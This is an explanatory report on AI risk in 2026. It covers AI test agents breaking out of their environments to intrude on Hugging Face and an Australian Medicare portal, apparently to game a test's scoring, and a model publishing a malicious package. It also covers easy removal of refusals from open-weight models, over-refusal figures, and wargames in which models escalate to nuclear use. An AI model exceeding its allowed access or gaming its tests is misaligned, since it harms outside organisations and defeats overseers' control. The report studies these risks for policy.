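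Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack on its systems by an AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI named its own models as the source.

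OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It ran them without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside an isolated test environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) put the number of agents involved at about 1,200. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion, which lasted about two and a half days, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report by SGGP on a lawsuit California filed in November.

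The agents opened five customer datasets but did not affect the site's models, applications or software packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was looking for answers to the test. METR, which helped to investigate, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents broke in to get a better score.

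Unnamed people familiar with the attack, cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, said that it took "mere hours" and that a talented hacker would have needed a couple of weeks. Two and a half days is longer than "mere hours" but still much faster than the hacker. However, 700 agents working for two and a half days amount to 1,750 days of work, compared with about 14 for the hacker, so the speed may owe as much to the number of agents as to their skill.

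Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model instead.

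### The Medicare statistics portal

The second case began before the first but became known after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

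The portal held no patient records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or passwords. Officials rated the impact "low". They took the portal offline in September as a precaution, and the minister responsible asked her department to move its data to a better-protected site.

No Australian agency noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while searching its own records for misbehaving models after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public.

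The government was also slow to respond. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. A nine-day delay would be more serious if an agent were still inside a more important system.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that he now thought it better to warn with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

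The known extent of the activity grew with further investigation. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

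### What the counts can show

Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report.

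Britain's AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in just 10 of the runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true share of runs with unauthorised actions under those test conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

OpenAI's figures suggest a much lower rate. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs. A hundred organisations in a billion runs would be one for every ten million runs, and the AISI figure is nearly a million times higher than that.

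The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a small set of tests, whether or not it affected an outside organisation. OpenAI counted organisations rather than runs, so the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face add only one to its count. OpenAI's review may also have missed cases.

Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use. Both the Hugging Face and the Medicare agents lacked the usual safeguards, which probably made intrusions more likely. But customers give agents tasks and access that no test covers, and often nobody reads the records afterwards. Even a very low rate could matter if agents do enough tasks. If one task in ten million led to an intrusion and people gave agents 50 million tasks a day, there would be five intrusions a day.

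A rise in disclosures does not prove a rise in incidents either, because the number of disclosures also depends on how much companies search. OpenAI found the June intrusion because it started looking after July. The week before the October hearing, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which used about 7,000 specialised processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data.

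The public also sees only what companies choose to publish. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. No court has tested that claim yet. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that to investigate such incidents properly, independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff, and search the training data to learn how often similar things happened there.

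### A company's test and another country's law

The Medicare test was internal to a San Francisco company, but its agent opened files in Australia. Australian officials did not know the test was running and had no right to inspect it. Because the agent could reach systems in Australia remotely, Australian security depended partly on how carefully an American company ran its experiments.

The case only partly fits the definition of a shared risk, since Australia could have prevented the intrusion by repairing or retiring an old portal. Kwon told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which is reasonable advice, though awkward coming from OpenAI. But no government can find every weak website it owns, whereas a developer that keeps its agents inside their test environment protects every country at once.

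Australian law forbids computer intrusion, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Laws against hacking usually punish someone who knowingly enters a computer without permission, and it is hard to identify anyone at OpenAI who did that.

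On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The offence would not depend on what anyone knew. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

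The Australian government also plans a regulator that can impose large penalties. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, which is now voluntary (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The published recommendation is weaker, asking the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The legislation will not reach Parliament until 2027, and the government has not published the review itself.

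OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting law. Both have customers in Australia and could lose business there. A developer that does no business in Australia could probably ignore Australian penalties, although its agents could reach Australian computers just as easily. The government hopes to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give the authorities more "access and influence".

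The Hugging Face attack was simpler in one respect, since the developer and the main victim were both American companies and US law applied. But the main federal law against hacking also requires intent. State officials have used other laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. In a civil suit, California accuses the company of testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its precautions. A separate private suit seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says that suit is without merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

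The European Union has gone further in writing such dangers into general law. Its new rules cover "systemic risks", including loss of control and cyber offence, and companies that break the rules could be fined a percentage of their worldwide turnover (SBS News).

### How an accident could look like an attack

For five days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was or why. Where a company would call the police, a government in the same position might suspect another government of the attack.

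If an AI agent in an American company's test opened files at a ministry in Beijing, the ministry's security staff would see connections from American computers and a methodical search through internal documents. A spy would leave much the same traces. The evidence that it was an accident would be in the agent's instructions and the test records, which the company holds.

Asking the company might not reveal who was responsible. If Australia had noticed the intrusion in June and asked OpenAI about it, OpenAI would probably have denied responsibility in good faith, because it did not find the incident until August. Its later admission would then have made the denial look like a lie. Identifying the model would not establish who was responsible either, since the Chinese state group in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, an American model.

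Most such mistakes would probably end in nothing worse than a diplomatic dispute. Governments constantly spy on each other and rarely respond to spying with force. Even after the enormously damaging NotPetya attack, the United States and Europe went no further than sanctions and criminal charges. Australia, a close American ally, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a review. The danger is greater between rivals, during a crisis, or if the agent enters a military network, where a commander might take the intrusion for the start of an attack and have only minutes to decide how to respond.

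Governments could also mistake deliberate spying for an accident. As accidents become familiar, a state that gets caught spying can claim that an agent escaped from a company's test. Accepting every such claim invites more spying, but a victim that never accepts them may retaliate for a real accident. Prompt notice of accidents would help with both problems, especially if the developer hands over records that the victim can compare with its own. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, partly because of these events.

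### From a statistics portal to a catastrophe

These incidents caused little recorded harm. Nobody is known to have died, and no power supply, hospital or payment system is known to have stopped. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes that a developer can correct, such as Anthropic's misconfigured tests. OpenAI says it has since isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their network access and increased monitoring.

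Others reply that the precautions will have to contain increasingly capable agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. AISI's cyber tests show that agents are becoming more capable. The cyber agencies of Australia and its four closest intelligence partners said in June that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use (Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026)). But greater ability does not by itself make an agent more likely to do things nobody asked for, and nobody has published a good measurement of how that tendency is changing.

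An agent can do serious damage without a destructive goal. The test file that the Medicare agent created did no harm on a statistics server, but a similar unplanned change on a computer that controls a water plant might stop the pumps. The disaster would still be local. As with the Ukrainian blackouts, the differences between industrial sites would make it hard for an agent to repeat the damage in many countries, especially by accident.

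Dependence on the same suppliers is a more plausible route to worldwide harm. Developers in many countries download models and software from Hugging Face, so a harmful change there could reach all of them. The agents made no such change, but the package that Mythos 5 published shows that an agent in a test can put harmful software where strangers will download it. That package reached 15 systems, while CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. To cause harm on that scale, an agent would need to alter something that millions of computers install automatically, and the change would have to go unnoticed until they had installed it.

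It is therefore important that developers notice quickly, and their record so far is poor. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to recognise the agents as its own, and nearly eight weeks after the Medicare breach to write it up. Once a developer notices, it can shut down agents that run on computers it controls, but not an agent that somebody else has built from a downloaded model.

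## Open-weight models released in one country and usable in all

The Chinese model Hugging Face used to help analyse the July attack was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai had published the model's weights in June, so both Hugging Face and any attacker could use it without the company's approval.

### What a download allows

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, where the developer cannot see how it is used. This privacy benefits extortion gangs as well as hospitals that want to summarise patients' records without sending them to an AI company.

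Developers train most models to refuse some requests. Companies that keep their weights private also add filters that check questions and answers, but these filters run on the company's servers, so people who download an open-weight model don't get them. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can alter the model until it stops refusing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this is often easy.

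Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their safeguards for every user at once.

Large models still need expensive hardware. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold, so most users would have to rent servers. But in 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

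### Why one country's rules are not enough

Suppose ten countries each have a developer that could publish a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and nine of the countries forbid publication. If the developer in the tenth publishes its model, people in all ten countries can download it. The nine governments can punish their own citizens for misusing the model and order local websites to remove it, but they cannot reach an attacker abroad or delete copies on private disks.

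Attackers can therefore use the most capable model that anyone has published, however strict other countries are. Chan's worry about attackers who look for the least restrictive system in the United States or China applies especially to open weights, because an attacker doesn't need an account with a foreign company.

A government has more power over an open-weight model before its release than after. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting advanced chips, an obvious candidate, might delay the next model but would do little about one that people have already downloaded.

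Only a few developers' releases add much to the risk. A company whose best model is a year behind the leading open ones adds hardly any danger by publishing it, because anyone can already download a better one. An agreement among the leading developers would therefore cover most of the risk for as long as they stayed ahead.

### How reliably the models refuse

In May 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander argued that China's open models are riskier than American ones. Their example was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which an evaluation had found less reliable than US models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. One model is limited evidence for a claim about a whole country's models, but a US government test in July found a similar difference in other Chinese models.

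The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and asked it a private set of sensitive biology questions. An AI grader judged whether each reply fully complied, and a second score measured how much relevant detail the reply contained. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model complied less often than the other Chinese models tested, including Kimi K2.6, but much more often than the American ones.

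GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose.

CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so a model could score badly for detailed answers that were wrong. CAISI also tested the American models with their public filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. The comparison fairly reflects what users get, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully.

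Results also depend on the questions asked. On *RefusalBench*, a test of biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but also 91% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 also refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, but only 3% of the harmless ones. A simple count of refusals would make K2.6 look very safe, even though it would be nearly useless to a biologist. The non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly than CAISI did. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of SaferAI's cyber or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

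All these tests understate what a determined user can get from an open-weight model, because they leave its refusals in place. Once a user removes the refusals, the danger depends on what the model can do. In biology, the best evidence of what models can do is still the Boston laboratory trial, in which unfiltered models from mid-2025 gave novices limited help.

### The lag behind closed models

In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On *The Last Ones*, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

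AISI summarised V4-Pro's lag behind the frontier as four to seven months. This probably understates the lag, because on the simulated network V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier when it came out.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It put the gap at 8 points on its index of general ability, which combines many tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

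| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The table doesn't show whether the cyber gap is closing or widening, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. AISI's two figures suggest that it is closing, but Epoch AI's later estimate, for GLM-5.3, is at least as large as the top of AISI's range.

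Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

### What a head start is worth to defenders

If open models took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained its abilities without its restrictions between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against that inference because its tests did not show whether open models could repeat such a large jump.

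Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was the first open model to come near the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished all 32 steps of *The Last Ones* in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. In 41 tests of building attacks on a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 tests.

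Suppose a restricted model finds 300 flaws in a program and the maintainers can fix ten a week. If this kind of delay lasts 17 weeks, or about four months, they fix 170 before attackers can download an equally good model. If it lasts 30 weeks, or about seven months, they fix all 300.

Users also have to install the fixes. If a company takes 13 weeks to install each one, then at the end of a 17-week head start it has only the fixes from the first four weeks, which is 40. With 30 weeks it has 170. In general, if maintainers fix *r* flaws a week, the head start lasts *L* weeks and installation takes *d* weeks, the number of flaws closed in time is

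*r* × (*L* − *d*),

as long as *L* is longer than *d* and some flaws remain. Lengthening the head start from 17 to 30 weeks gives a company that installs fixes immediately less than twice as much protection, but gives the slow company more than four times as much. A few months' delay in publishing weights is therefore most valuable to organisations like the small water company with old equipment.

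The calculation overstates the head start, because attackers can use weaker models to study the fixes. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, so even someone who updated on the first possible day would have been vulnerable for a while. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

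A head start is probably less useful in biology than in cyber operations, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for a pathogen that does not exist yet. Governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders, but many suppliers would have to agree. AISI also warns that its cyber results do not show how long the lag is in other fields.

### American and European weights

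*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. American companies and the French company Mistral also publish weights. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal device. Cisco has published models that search for flaws in software.

Poor safety practice extends beyond China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. American rules may also have a gap. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but, according to The Next Web, does not cover open ones.

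Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That could draw ordinary users away from less careful developers. It would do little to stop attackers, who could still use whichever model suits them best.

### Chinese tests, delays and withheld weights

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for severe dangers, but that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish such results. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that the companies had published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Many of the 857 were probably small or minor variants, so the share may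 be higher for the models that matter most.

Chinese research institutes have been more open. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Its "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" are scenarios that could lead to them. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone should stay unreleased until its developer has reduced the risk. No model reached the red zone in the first round of tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's risk analysis in February.

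The yellow zone's deployment controls work only while the developer runs the model, so a model that needs them is probably unsuitable for open-weight release.

In the second half of 2026, companies began to change how they released models. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, vetted security partners tested the model, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The delay gives a company that installs fixes in one week time to do so before the release, but a company that takes thirteen weeks would still be vulnerable.

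By November other developers had gone further. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without publishing its weights. Removing an ability should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skill. But much of the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a defender, so it may be hard to remove offensive abilities without also removing defensive ones.

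These changes followed pressure from Beijing. In September the standards committee TC260 published a new version of its safety framework, which warned that the most powerful models could get around safeguards and resist being shut down. In October the commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad. Charles Li, an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson, thinks Beijing increasingly treats these abilities as strategic assets. If so, China might keep its strongest models for itself, which would deny them to both foreign attackers and defenders, as the American order against Anthropic did in June.

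In December DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its models' weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. They cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless its analysis documents a margin of safety. The company does that analysis itself, so outsiders have to trust the result.

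### Whether to share a release threshold

Under a shared release threshold, no developer would publish the weights of a model whose dangerous abilities exceeded a set level. Chan proposes common US–Chinese guidelines for how models respond on cyber, chemical and biological subjects. For open-weight models, such guidelines would have to apply to what the model can do, since users can remove its refusals. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, thinks rivals could agree on open biology models because they share the danger.

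Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July, when commercial models would not help, is a good argument for releasing model weights openly. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. He seems right about hospitals, but their slowness is also a reason to give the people who protect them good tools.

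Researchers also need weights to study how models work, and a company that builds a service on a downloaded copy knows the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. In the exchange Chan opened, Qi Haotian warns that broad limits on the spread of AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He wants to restrict only clearly defined dangerous uses, which is difficult with open weights because people who download a model can use it for any purpose.

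Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly publish capable models after independent risk tests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes many warnings about AI safety are sincere, but he points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheap open models threaten the business of the American companies issuing those warnings. This conflict of interest doesn't make the warnings false, but it is a reason to base any threshold on independent tests.

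Opponents of a strict threshold also ask how much danger each release adds to what attackers already have. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the simulated network, but attackers could already download GLM-5.2, which averaged 11, so by this measure the release added only six steps.

This is the right way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. If each new model is only six steps better than the last, each developer can describe its contribution as small, and after a few releases anyone can download a model that finishes the whole attack. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but one tied to the current frontier might not. DeepSeek's condition applies to models at or beyond the frontier. If the frontier means the best closed models, a developer that stays four months behind them could publish everything it makes.

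## AI in military and nuclear decisions

A military AI system can endanger other countries even if only its owner can use it, because an incident can escalate into a wider war. The likelihood of escalation depends on what goes wrong and who the adversary is.

### Guns, advice and exchanges of fire

In October 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Investigators blamed a mechanical fault, but faulty software could cause the same kind of accident. Weapons that choose their own targets, whether they use AI or simpler rules, can go wrong in more ways. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

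A crew that controls its weapon can still attack the wrong target if it follows a mistaken computer recommendation. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen. A chatbot that summarises intelligence for a general could cause the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, even if it doesn't control any weapons.

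Two automated forces can react to each other faster than people can intervene. Suppose two navies have drones patrolling the same strait, each set to return fire within two seconds. If one drone misidentifies a flare as a shot, the two could exchange ten shots in 20 seconds, before either commander has time to respond. This could happen with both drones following their instructions and without either government choosing to fight.

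There is no well-documented military example of automated systems escalating a conflict by reacting to each other, but financial markets provide a close parallel. In May 2010 automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and American share prices briefly lost about 9% of their value before recovering most of it the same afternoon. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no comparable authority could stop both sides in a confrontation between two hostile navies.

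### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow that received the warning. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and its leaders seriously feared an American attack.

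Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

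Petrov probably deserves less credit for preventing a nuclear war than popular accounts give him. He had no authority to launch anything, and the generals above him might have doubted the warning too. But if their own officer had reported that an attack was under way, they would have had only minutes to decide.

His judgement added an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the satellite data did not contain. Engineers could have programmed a computer to distrust a report of five missiles, but only if they had thought of that case beforehand.

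Human judgement can also make things worse. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when some of its crew reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them. The ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The captain shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Petrov had a second source of information and a few minutes to wait for it. A person who has neither may do little more than formally approve a machine's warning.

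### Why most failures stay local

The South African gun, the Patriot and the *Vincennes* harmed the people in their line of fire. The victims belonged to the operators' own army, to an ally, or to a country that was in no position to fight a wider war with the United States. Military AI will probably cause many more accidents, most of them like these.

An accident between nuclear powers does not always escalate. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. India blamed its officers and dismissed three of them.

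The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and one unarmed missile did not look like the start of a war. The same accident would be far more dangerous if the two armies had already exchanged fire. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the next attack has a reason to use them first, and so does its rival.

### Famine after a nuclear war

The blast and fires of a nuclear war would kill people mainly in the countries under attack, but people in the rest of the world could starve. Sunlight would heat the soot from burning cities and lift it into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would dim the sun for years and shorten growing seasons everywhere.

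Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the effect on food in a 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food*. They fed several amounts of soot into a climate model and used its temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to calculate harvests and fish catches. These are three of their six main scenarios:

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
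| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column describes a scenario in which countries stop trading food, and those without enough feed as many people as they can and let the rest starve. Continued trade or new sources of food would save many lives. Riots and the collapse of fertiliser supplies, which the study left out, would increase the death toll.

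The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, so there would be no lasting cooling. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little burnable material and simulated the fires for too short a time. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere depends heavily on how much there is to burn.

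Evidence from real fires is mixed. When Iraqi troops set Kuwait's oil wells alight in 1991, the smoke stayed low, although some scientists had expected it to rise and cool a large region. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did rise, from about 12 to 23 km over two months. That supports the theory that sunlight can lift soot, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

Even if a nuclear war produced 5 million tonnes of soot rather than 37 million, an estimated 255 million people would still be left without food. But if the Los Alamos team is right about a war between India and Pakistan, that war would cause hardly any of this famine. A war between the United States and Russia would involve so many more cities and weapons that even someone who doubts the soot models should expect grave harm in other countries, if only because world trade would collapse.

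Nuclear escalation therefore has a good claim to be a global danger. Whether AI makes it more likely is much harder to establish.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that staff in US national security agencies have begun to use language models and that developers are building versions to help senior officials plan. Researchers cannot create a real crisis to test what such a system would recommend, so they use games that simulate one.

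*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first wargames played by language models. Copies of the same model played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all of which companies have long since replaced. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

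Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

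In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Players reached all-out nuclear war in only three games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through an accident rule. Payne had included this rule to sometimes replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had actually chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

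The accident rule applied to 5–15% of nuclear-level actions. At 10%, a player who takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident, so a long nuclear confrontation is dangerous even if each step seems fairly safe.

GPT-5.2's behaviour differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost to both other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

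Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no player ever chose one. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules of the game may explain much of it. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A player that conceded would usually have fallen further behind. One side's gain in this game was always the other's loss, whereas real leaders can both gain from a compromise, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962.

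A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for a single recommendation each time. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers on escalation. Threats of nuclear force were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

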